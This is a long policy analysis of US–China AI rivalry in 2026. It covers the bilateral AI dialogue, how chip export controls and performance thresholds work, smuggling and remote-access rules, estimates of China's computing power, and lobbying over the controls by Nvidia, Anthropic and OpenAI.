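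Supporters of regulation can also have a stake in the China question. Anthropic wants safety rules at home and limits on China's access to chips, and a weaker Chinese industry would mean fewer competitors. Chinese state media often make this point. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a China Daily editorial called the American executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. The Chinese state owns China Daily and wants its own companies to catch up.

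Some people who worry about China have no obvious commercial interest, and they do not all oppose regulation. As national security adviser in 2024, Jake Sullivan called for more AI investment to strengthen the country's position against China, while the administration he served required some safety reporting. He later joined the 17 former officials who defended Anthropic. They used the China argument to protect a safeguard, warning that if the United States excluded the company, it could lose access to advanced models while competing with China. Former officials often advise companies, so their private ties would need checking before anyone called them disinterested.

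The usual warning therefore combines two claims. The first is that a Chinese lead would harm the United States, which many people with no commercial interest in the matter believe. The second is that a particular safety rule would bring about such a lead. Supporting that claim requires an estimate of the delay the rule would cause, which the speakers quoted here do not give.

Trump's position shifted within two months. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The next day, according to Frudd, he said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". He had also allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the race decides everything.

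### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could reduce the danger on both sides, which would make domestic rules less of a disadvantage. The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials met shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

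After that visit, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The quoted passages describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither limits what a developer may build.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expects the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such exchanges could reduce total risk without slowing anyone down. In the earlier example, rules leave total risk at 9 per cent, and the rival has a 40 per cent chance of leading. If better testing cut the rival's risk of disaster from 15 to 12 per cent, total risk would fall to 7.8 per cent.

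The talks might also replace guesses with facts. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) value the talks because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. But in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, so learning that a rival is close behind could make both sides hurry. Test methods and incident reports are safer to exchange than information about capabilities.

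The results so far are modest. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA points out that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. It is wider than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But nobody has defined a major action or said how either side would check the other's compliance, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds might satisfy the new agreement.

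Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States "must stay ahead". If so, the dialogue leaves the trade-off almost unchanged, because each government can still gain by moving faster. The dialogue would begin to ease the trade-off if both countries adopted the same test for dangerous models and each let the other see enough of its results to trust them. The incident channel could be useful sooner. A prompt warning about escaped agents could stop one government from mistaking a company's accident for an attack by the other.

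## How chip export controls work and what they have done to China's AI

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. If these controls keep Chinese developers well behind, US safety rules become less risky, because delaying US developers is less likely to give a foreign programme the lead. That benefit may not last if the controls mainly push China to build its own chips.

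### What the controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues licences. In the original October 2022 rule, BIS (2022) pointed to China's fast supercomputers and its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS gave its military reasoning in more detail, explaining that AI models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance systems.

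An exporter needs a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level. For the most powerful chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses unless there is a strong reason to agree. Since 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send any chip above the set level to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country.

BIS also keeps a blacklist called the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to a company on the list and usually cannot get one. On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the list, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping China get restricted chips.

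The foreign direct product rule extends US law to goods that never pass through the United States. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under it if the factory used American software or equipment. Without this rule, a Chinese company could design a powerful AI chip and order it from a foreign factory. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added checks for foundries, which make chips that other companies design. Foundries must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to rebut this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

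Other controls are meant to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. They cover chip-making equipment and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). This memory sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Even if a Chinese factory can make a fast processor, without this memory the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

### Calculating a chip's performance

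BIS ranks chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Many chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so speed times bit length is the same for both. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

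Manufacturers often advertise a speed that a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data, but the rule uses the lower "dense" speed, measured without skipping zeros. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives a dense speed of 1,979 trillion for both the H100 and the H200. The H20 figure comes from CompareAll's *NVIDIA GeForce H20 (96GB)*, a product listing that does not name its source.

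| Chip | Dense operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 16 | 2,368 | About half |

A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more is in the most restricted class. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in that class if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without the density rule, a buyer could get round the TPP limit by joining many small, advanced chips together.

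The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says that the H100 and H200 exceed current thresholds by "almost 10x". That figure is right for the 1,600 threshold but three times too high for the 4,800 threshold.

A lower class of data-centre chips starts at a TPP of 2,400 for most designs, or 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and its density is below 3.2 if its processor is larger than 740 square millimetres. The 2,368 figure is unsourced, but being just under the 2,400 threshold makes it more credible, because Nvidia designed the chip to comply with the thresholds.

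Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 76 per cent more memory and 43 per cent more memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory. More memory and bandwidth help a finished model answer long questions quickly. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H200's TPP but 68 per cent of its memory, so it is much closer to the H200 in running models than in training them. As developers use more of their computing power to run models, a limit based on TPP alone restricts them less.

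### The rules from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | Licences for AI chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | New thresholds | TPP and density limits; more countries; Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment | Limits on high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and more foreign-made goods |
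| January 2025 | Foundry checks | Foundries must presume that advanced processors are controlled |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licence requirement, due to start in May |
| April 2025 | H20 | Licence required for China; limited exports approved later |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule dropped | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the rule |
| December 2025 | H200 | Trump says he will allow sales to China in return for a fee |
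| January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies; Diffusion Rule formally repealed |

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that the 2023 revision was meant to stop designers from engineering chips to fall just below the earlier limits. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Designers can see from a published threshold exactly how much performance to remove, so BIS had to choose between revising the threshold repeatedly and restricting a particular product, as it did with the H20.

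The H200 decision, by contrast, loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Calculating TPP from the advertised speed, without correcting it to the dense-matrix figure, would give 31,664 and wrongly exclude the chip.

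The rule also requires sellers to serve American customers first. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. This cap applies to each product separately, so it does not limit China's total purchases. An independent American laboratory must check samples before export, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that a banned company cannot use the chips remotely.

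Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* calls such sales a substantial departure from a strategy of denying powerful computing to rivals. It describes the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the ratio is 6.7.

Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals were a large change in policy, but they had not yet given Chinese developers any more computing power.

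### Smuggling, renting and domestic chips

Smugglers usually route chips through intermediaries in other countries. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. According to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investor site, he told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He added that no single company could stop it, because computer makers buy the chips and resell them inside their machines.

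The number of chips smuggled into China is hard to estimate. Writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. An H200 draws up to 700 watts. If servers and cooling double that, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H200s. That is a very large number for an illegal trade, and an error of a few percent in the assumed power per chip would change it by tens of thousands.

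A Chinese company could also rent time on chips located abroad. The 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. For 18 months after the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, nothing replaced it, and data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore.

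The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. Linked data centres count together. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, these would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which many AI safety laws begin to apply, so the limit is far below what a frontier training run needs.

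Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also claims that this kind of renting has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many companies that had been doing it openly.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, mainly because of the risk of diversion. American companies building there are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a licence requirement also applies to the United Arab Emirates, and that repealing the Diffusion Rule removed that rule's export control on model weights.

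The rule will be difficult to enforce because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, and the same chips can train a chatbot. An inspector who counts the machines in a data centre cannot tell which purpose they serve, so BIS will depend on customer records and operators' honesty. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, which would help against smuggling but would not reveal who is renting the chip or why.

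Washington has a harder time restricting chips that China designs and makes itself, the best known of which are Huawei's. The number of processors Huawei makes can overstate supply, because some fail testing and others have to wait for memory. Multiplying the number of finished chips by the TPP of each gives a more useful estimate. If a domestic chip had a TPP of 8,000, for example, Huawei would need to finish nearly two million of them to match the total TPP of a million H200s.

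### China's supply of computing power

The most detailed estimates cited in *Chip-Exportkontrollen* come from the Institute for Progress, which campaigns for tight controls. The institute estimates how many H100 chips it would take to match China's computing power.

| Estimate | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Available to China by the end of 2026 | 1.7 million |
| Of which abroad (23 per cent) | About 390,000 |
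| Expected addition in 2027 without the new rule | 1.3 million |
| Of which rented abroad (about half) | About 650,000 |

If the November rule halved the growth in rented computing power, China would have about 2.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 3 million. If the rule stopped that growth altogether, it would have about 2.35 million. In either case, China's supply would still grow by at least 38 per cent in a year.

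By the same estimates, the H200 decision could have a large effect on China's supply. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 880,000 chips of that class would have increased China's end-2026 supply by about half. The November rule would take away less than that in its first year, even if it ended all growth in renting.

These figures are hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' estimate of smuggling. If 77 per cent of China's supply is inside the country, that is about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, and 1.1 million smuggled H200s would account for more than four-fifths of it, leaving little for Huawei's chips and everything Nvidia sold legally. Either China has more computing power than the Institute for Progress estimates, or the 1.5 gigawatts includes chips that the institute's total leaves out.

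Under the institute's forecast without the new rule, China's supply of computing power would grow by 76 per cent in 2027, but its share of the world total would still fall if supply elsewhere grew faster. A falling share would matter for competition, since companies need computing power to run experiments and serve customers. But a developer with enough computing power to do dangerous work can do it however much its competitors have.

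Companies' behavior is also evidence of scarcity. Chinese companies signed multi-year rental contracts abroad, and smugglers risked prison to supply others. They would have had less reason to do so if domestic chips had been plentiful and equally good. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* cites an ABC News report that several Chinese developers are stretching the time between model releases from six months to a year or more. The report appeared on 4 December, about two weeks after the rule took effect and well before the 90 days ended, so the developers were probably reacting to an expected shortage as well as an existing one. They may also have other reasons for the delay, such as the rising cost of each new model.

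### Why a capability lag does not measure the controls' effect

The disadvantage appears smaller in models than in chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports Mozilla's estimate of just over four months. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks.

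Critics of the controls can point to these figures as a sign of failure, and supporters can use them to show that China is still behind. Neither reading is safe. The effect of the controls is

effect = lag with controls − lag without controls

and nobody has observed the lag without controls. If Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up, a four-month lag could be entirely due to the controls. If they would have been four months behind anyway, because of a later start or less money, the controls achieved nothing.

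Comparing open models with closed ones is also different from comparing Chinese models with American ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish some too, and a Chinese developer may keep its best model private. American companies test models for months before releasing them, so the lag between released models can understate their lead.

Copying matters at least as much. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing used for the best models grows fourfold a year and a Chinese developer has a tenth as much as an American competitor. If only computing mattered, the Chinese developer would be about 20 months behind. If it were actually four months behind, better methods, published research and learning from American models would have made up the other 16. Better chip controls would do little about any of these. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers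 would be about twice as far behind if they could learn less from American models, which fits this explanation.

A short lag in model quality can also hide a large gap in computing capacity. A developer with few chips may be able to train one excellent model but not offer it to hundreds of millions of people or run thousands of copies to do research. Tests of a single model do not measure this capacity. It will matter more if AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors, because the number of copies a company can run would then affect how fast its models improve.

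The November rule gives researchers a better way to measure the effect. They could compare Chinese developers that relied on foreign data centres with similar ones that did not, before and after the 90 days end. If the first group slows down much more than the second, the rule is a likely cause. Researchers would need to know which companies were renting capacity and how much, but the companies have good reason to hide this.

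### Buying time for caution

Supporters argue that a larger American lead gives developers time to test models and fix problems before a competitor overtakes them. The evidence from chips gives this some support, since China's computing supply would probably grow more slowly under the November rule and Chinese companies try hard to get American chips.

If American companies use a longer lead to race each other, the controls weaken China without making AI safer. Controls therefore work best as a safety measure alongside domestic rules that require every leading developer to use some of the extra time for caution.

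The argument also assumes that Chinese developers would use the lead less carefully. China's government has fewer enforceable rules on catastrophic risk, but the companies show some concern about it. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that ByteDance has set up a team to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

### Self-reliance and a faster race

Opponents of the controls expect China to replace what it cannot buy. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's objection to the 2022 rule, which was that the constituent expected foreign products, including Chinese ones, to fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that put only American companies at a disadvantage. It also rejected a long delay before new rules take effect, because six months' notice of the 2022 controls would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

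The clearest recent evidence for the objection is Huawei's announcement that its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Because of the controls, customers who might otherwise prefer Nvidia buy from Huawei, and that income pays for better chips. But an earlier launch doesn't guarantee large-scale production, and chip supplies in China remain tight. China was also trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology long before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of the effort.

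How much time the controls buy depends on the speed of replacement. If they deny China *D* chips a year but cause its factories to add an extra *A* chips to their yearly output each year, domestic production makes up the annual loss after

*D*/*A* years

Suppose the controls deny China the equivalent of 600,000 H100s a year. If China's extra domestic output grows by 100,000 a year, replacing that supply takes six years. If it grows by 300,000 a year, replacement takes two. Controls on memory and chip-making equipment are meant to keep that growth small, so selling China more equipment while restricting finished chips would be a poor way to gain time. Six years could be very valuable if the most dangerous systems arrive within that period, but much less valuable if they arrive later.

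Selling American chips to China would not necessarily stop it from replacing them. The US government restricted the H20, then approved some exports, and later offered the better H200. A Chinese company that relied on American chips would have to plan for another reversal, so it might buy them while they were available and still support Huawei as insurance. In that case, the sales would increase China's computing power now without doing much to slow its chip industry.

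Critics also say that the controls make the race more hostile. In one version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which measures how bad it would be for a rival to win. If controls increased the lead by 50 per cent and enmity by 20 per cent, the leader's safety level would rise by 25 per cent, or to the model's maximum if that is lower. If they increased the lead by only 10 per cent and enmity by the same 20 per cent, the safety level would fall by about 8 per cent. Nobody has measured how much the real controls have changed either the lead or enmity.

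The controls have not prevented the two governments from talking. The rule on rented computing took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. This is only weak evidence that controls and safety talks can coexist, because the meeting achieved little and Chinese companies had not yet felt the rule's full effect.

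## Who shapes the export controls

Critics make two opposite charges of capture about the US chip controls: that Nvidia and other sellers get the rules loosened to keep a large market, and that American AI developers want them tightened to hold back Chinese competitors. Both could be true, since the government has loosened and tightened the controls at different times. Both groups of companies say that what they want is good for national security.

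### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the United States is best served if the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

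The argument for selling chips abroad is that developers write software for a particular kind of chip and find it hard to switch, so a customer who starts with Huawei may stay with Huawei. Foreign sales also pay for research. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former member of Congress compares the chip controls with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

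The satellite case shows that export controls can help foreign competitors. But Huawei might have grown even if Nvidia had sold more chips, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry either way. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to make this argument, whether or not it is right. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, but earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

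### White House access and the revenue-sharing deals

Huang told the senators that he had given $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This is good evidence that Huang had access to Trump, but it does not show what he got in return.

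In 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 and then the H200 to China, and asked for a share of the revenue. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Trump announced in August that the government would receive 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed sales, and later tied approval of the H200 to a 25 per cent fee. Newsmax names the H200 in both cases, but the August deal concerned the H20, and Trump did not offer the more powerful H200 until December.

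Revenue sharing gives the government a financial reason to approve exports. If the nearly 880,000 chips approved by May 2026 sold for an illustrative $25,000 each, the sales would be worth $22 billion, and a 25 per cent fee on all of them would bring in $5.5 billion. Refusing a licence would then cost the government money, while charging a fee does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. However, the government was not simply doing what Nvidia wanted, since it asked for a quarter of the revenue.

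The government also had its own aims. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked renewed H20 sales to China to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. Trump's adviser David Sacks and others in the administration did not want to give up market share to Chinese chip makers. Trump might therefore have traded chips for magnets even if he had never met Huang. Records of the talks could show whether China asked for the chips and whether American officials had planned to offer them before Nvidia lobbied for the sales.

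### Was the H200 decision capture?

The H200 decision passes the first part of the three-part test because Huang lobbied for months before Trump announced it. The rule also changed, in January 2026. Nvidia probably contributed to the change, but the fee, the trade talks and the administration's views on market share could each explain part of it.

The realistic alternative against which to judge harm is the earlier policy of refusing nearly all such sales. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times investigation which found that some of the approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. The decision created a serious risk, but Nvidia has since halted the sales, and there is no evidence so far that they gave Chinese developers more computing power. The decision therefore passes the first part of the test and probably the second, but not the third.

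### Nvidia's opposition in Congress

The GAIN AI Act would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators later removed it. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against the act, with support from the White House. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican sponsor, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the act. Lobbying reports do not break spending down by bill, so the public cannot check that figure.

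Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. At the hearing he said he did not recall the remark or know the bill's details, but he now argued that Americans should get the best chips first. The January rule on the H200 already put American customers first, which provided part of the bill's protection for that chip, but the administration can change the rule without Congress.

The record is clearer here than for the H200, because Nvidia opposed a specific bill and Congress dropped it. The White House also opposed the bill, which might have been enough to defeat it without Nvidia, unless Nvidia prompted that opposition.

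The industry also resisted the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to be trackable after export. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's public hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, adds that the company signalled openness to government limits on exports to US adversaries, after resisting tighter controls for years.

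Nvidia's announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least when the customer cooperates. It does not show that the software would work against a smuggler who tried to disable it. The company may have changed its view because the technology improved, but the timing suggests that political pressure mattered too.

Nvidia's critics in Congress include Republicans. In January 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, clashed with Sacks over the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say in chip exports. Conservative activists said the bill would take power away from Trump. Mast called one such attack "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points", and his committee approved the bill 42 to 2.

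The original version of that bill was weaker than the dispute suggests. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked a licence with a joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually have needed two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. The bill would mainly have revealed planned sales before they happened.

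### What the AI developers want

Anthropic wants tighter export controls and publicly supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chip-making equipment. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the company left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, over the issue in September 2026. The association had been trying to soften the bills.

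This position has drawbacks for Anthropic. The Japan News' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Nvidia as a major backer of the company. Only six months before Anthropic left the trade association, whose members also include OpenAI, the group had criticised the Pentagon's plan to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. But Anthropic could gain from tighter controls, because its Chinese competitors would have less computing power and American buyers might find it easier to get chips.

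Export controls have also hurt Anthropic. According to RBC-Ukraine, citing TechCrunch, the Trump administration began requiring an export licence for the company's most advanced models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not reliably keep foreigners out of its online service, so it switched the models off for the general public. The government lifted the requirement after the company agreed to report malicious use and work with officials on future releases. Asian developers had meanwhile released models that came close to Anthropic's. Anthropic would probably have prevented the licence requirement if it controlled export policy.

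OpenAI's position has changed several times. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, and Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, describe most of the steps:

| Date | What OpenAI did, or reportedly did |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China |
| October 2025 | Asked the White House to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing |
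| June 2026 | Proposed to "strengthen export controls" in one line that did not name China |
| October 2026 | Stopped pushing for limits on chip sales, according to Politico's sources |
| November 2026 | Told legislators privately that it supported tighter controls, according to Bloomberg's sources |

In its March 2025 proposals, OpenAI also asked the government to restrict Chinese-produced models that it considered a risk to privacy and security. It urged the government to adopt frontier AI tools as quickly as private companies do. Restrictions on Chinese models and more government purchases would both have helped OpenAI's business.

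If OpenAI mainly wanted to hold back Chinese competitors, it would probably have pressed for chip controls throughout. Its relationship with Nvidia may explain its silence. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026 and in August agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease. A lobbyist told Politico that OpenAI also did not want to challenge Trump. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI supported tighter controls. Opposing Nvidia had become much less risky by then, but OpenAI had reportedly been considering the measures for months.

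The company says it supports the controls because a lead in chips allows time for caution and oversight, the same reason other supporters give.

### Copying and open-weight models

Developers also complain about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against the company. The evidence comes largely from Anthropic's own systems, which outsiders cannot inspect. If much of what Chinese developers learn from American models comes through distillation, stopping it could widen the American lead considerably, which would help Anthropic's business. Stopping distillation would also make it harder for a careless developer to acquire dangerous capabilities cheaply.

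In July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. OpenAI signed it later, but Anthropic did not. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models, according to *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI company isnt advocating for ban*, apparently a reprint of a CNBC article, quotes him as saying that "protectionist bans" would not address his most serious security concerns. He wanted to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

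Amodei denies that Anthropic wants to outlaw its competitors' products, but the company still has an interest in the matter, because the first two of his proposals would make it harder for Chinese developers to compete. Nvidia has an opposing interest, since people who run open-weight models themselves need chips.

Two analysts outside these companies think both safety and self-interest motivate them. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American developers had "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". She found it suspicious that they called for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the developers' safety views are sincere, but he opposes closing the market to Chinese AI. Neither analyst provides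 evidence that a developer changed a particular export rule.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's leadership crisis

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported on Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China. The newspaper also reported that US intelligence officials had concluded the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset.

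That allegation remains unproven. Infobae's *Estados Unidos oficializa la investigación contra Megaspeed por el presunto desvío* (2026) notes that Reuters could not independently verify it, and MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report in which the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion. China denies it. Huang acknowledged an affair and testified he had never given the former executive confidential information. He resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

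The government's handling of Megaspeed matters more to the question of capture than Huang's private life does. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later, federal agents inspected Megaspeed's site and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Yet the government did not put Megaspeed on its export blacklist until 23 November 2026. *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed.

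Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had been investigating an Nvidia customer for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, which then handed the case to the Justice Department. If Nvidia got officials to go easy on the customer, that would be capture through enforcement. But the department says it followed proper procedure, and a transfer to criminal prosecutors is not obviously lenient. The messages between Nvidia's lawyers and the department would be the best evidence. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

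Senators also questioned whether Nvidia had misled the public. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang said in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list five months earlier. Huang said his statements were truthful, that he learned of the listing only later and that Nvidia still had no proof against Megaspeed. He made the November statement shortly before Trump approved the H200 sales, when officials had good reason to want to know about smuggling.

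Mast, who had also questioned Nvidia's general counsel, suggested a more ordinary explanation. He says in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) that the company probably had the compliance controls of a video game chip maker. Poor compliance would be a reason for stricter rules, but it would not be capture.

### The year-end defence bill

The scandal helped the bills that Nvidia had resisted. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill already included three of them in early November, before Huang resigned. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to keep them in the final package. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, says Scott was the last legislator whose approval was needed. Congress had not voted on the package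 by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

| Bill | What it would do | Fate by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over China | Negotiators dropped it from the 2025 defence bill |
| SAFE Chips Act | Extend existing restrictions for over two years | Introduced in December 2025; not one of the three bills in the package |
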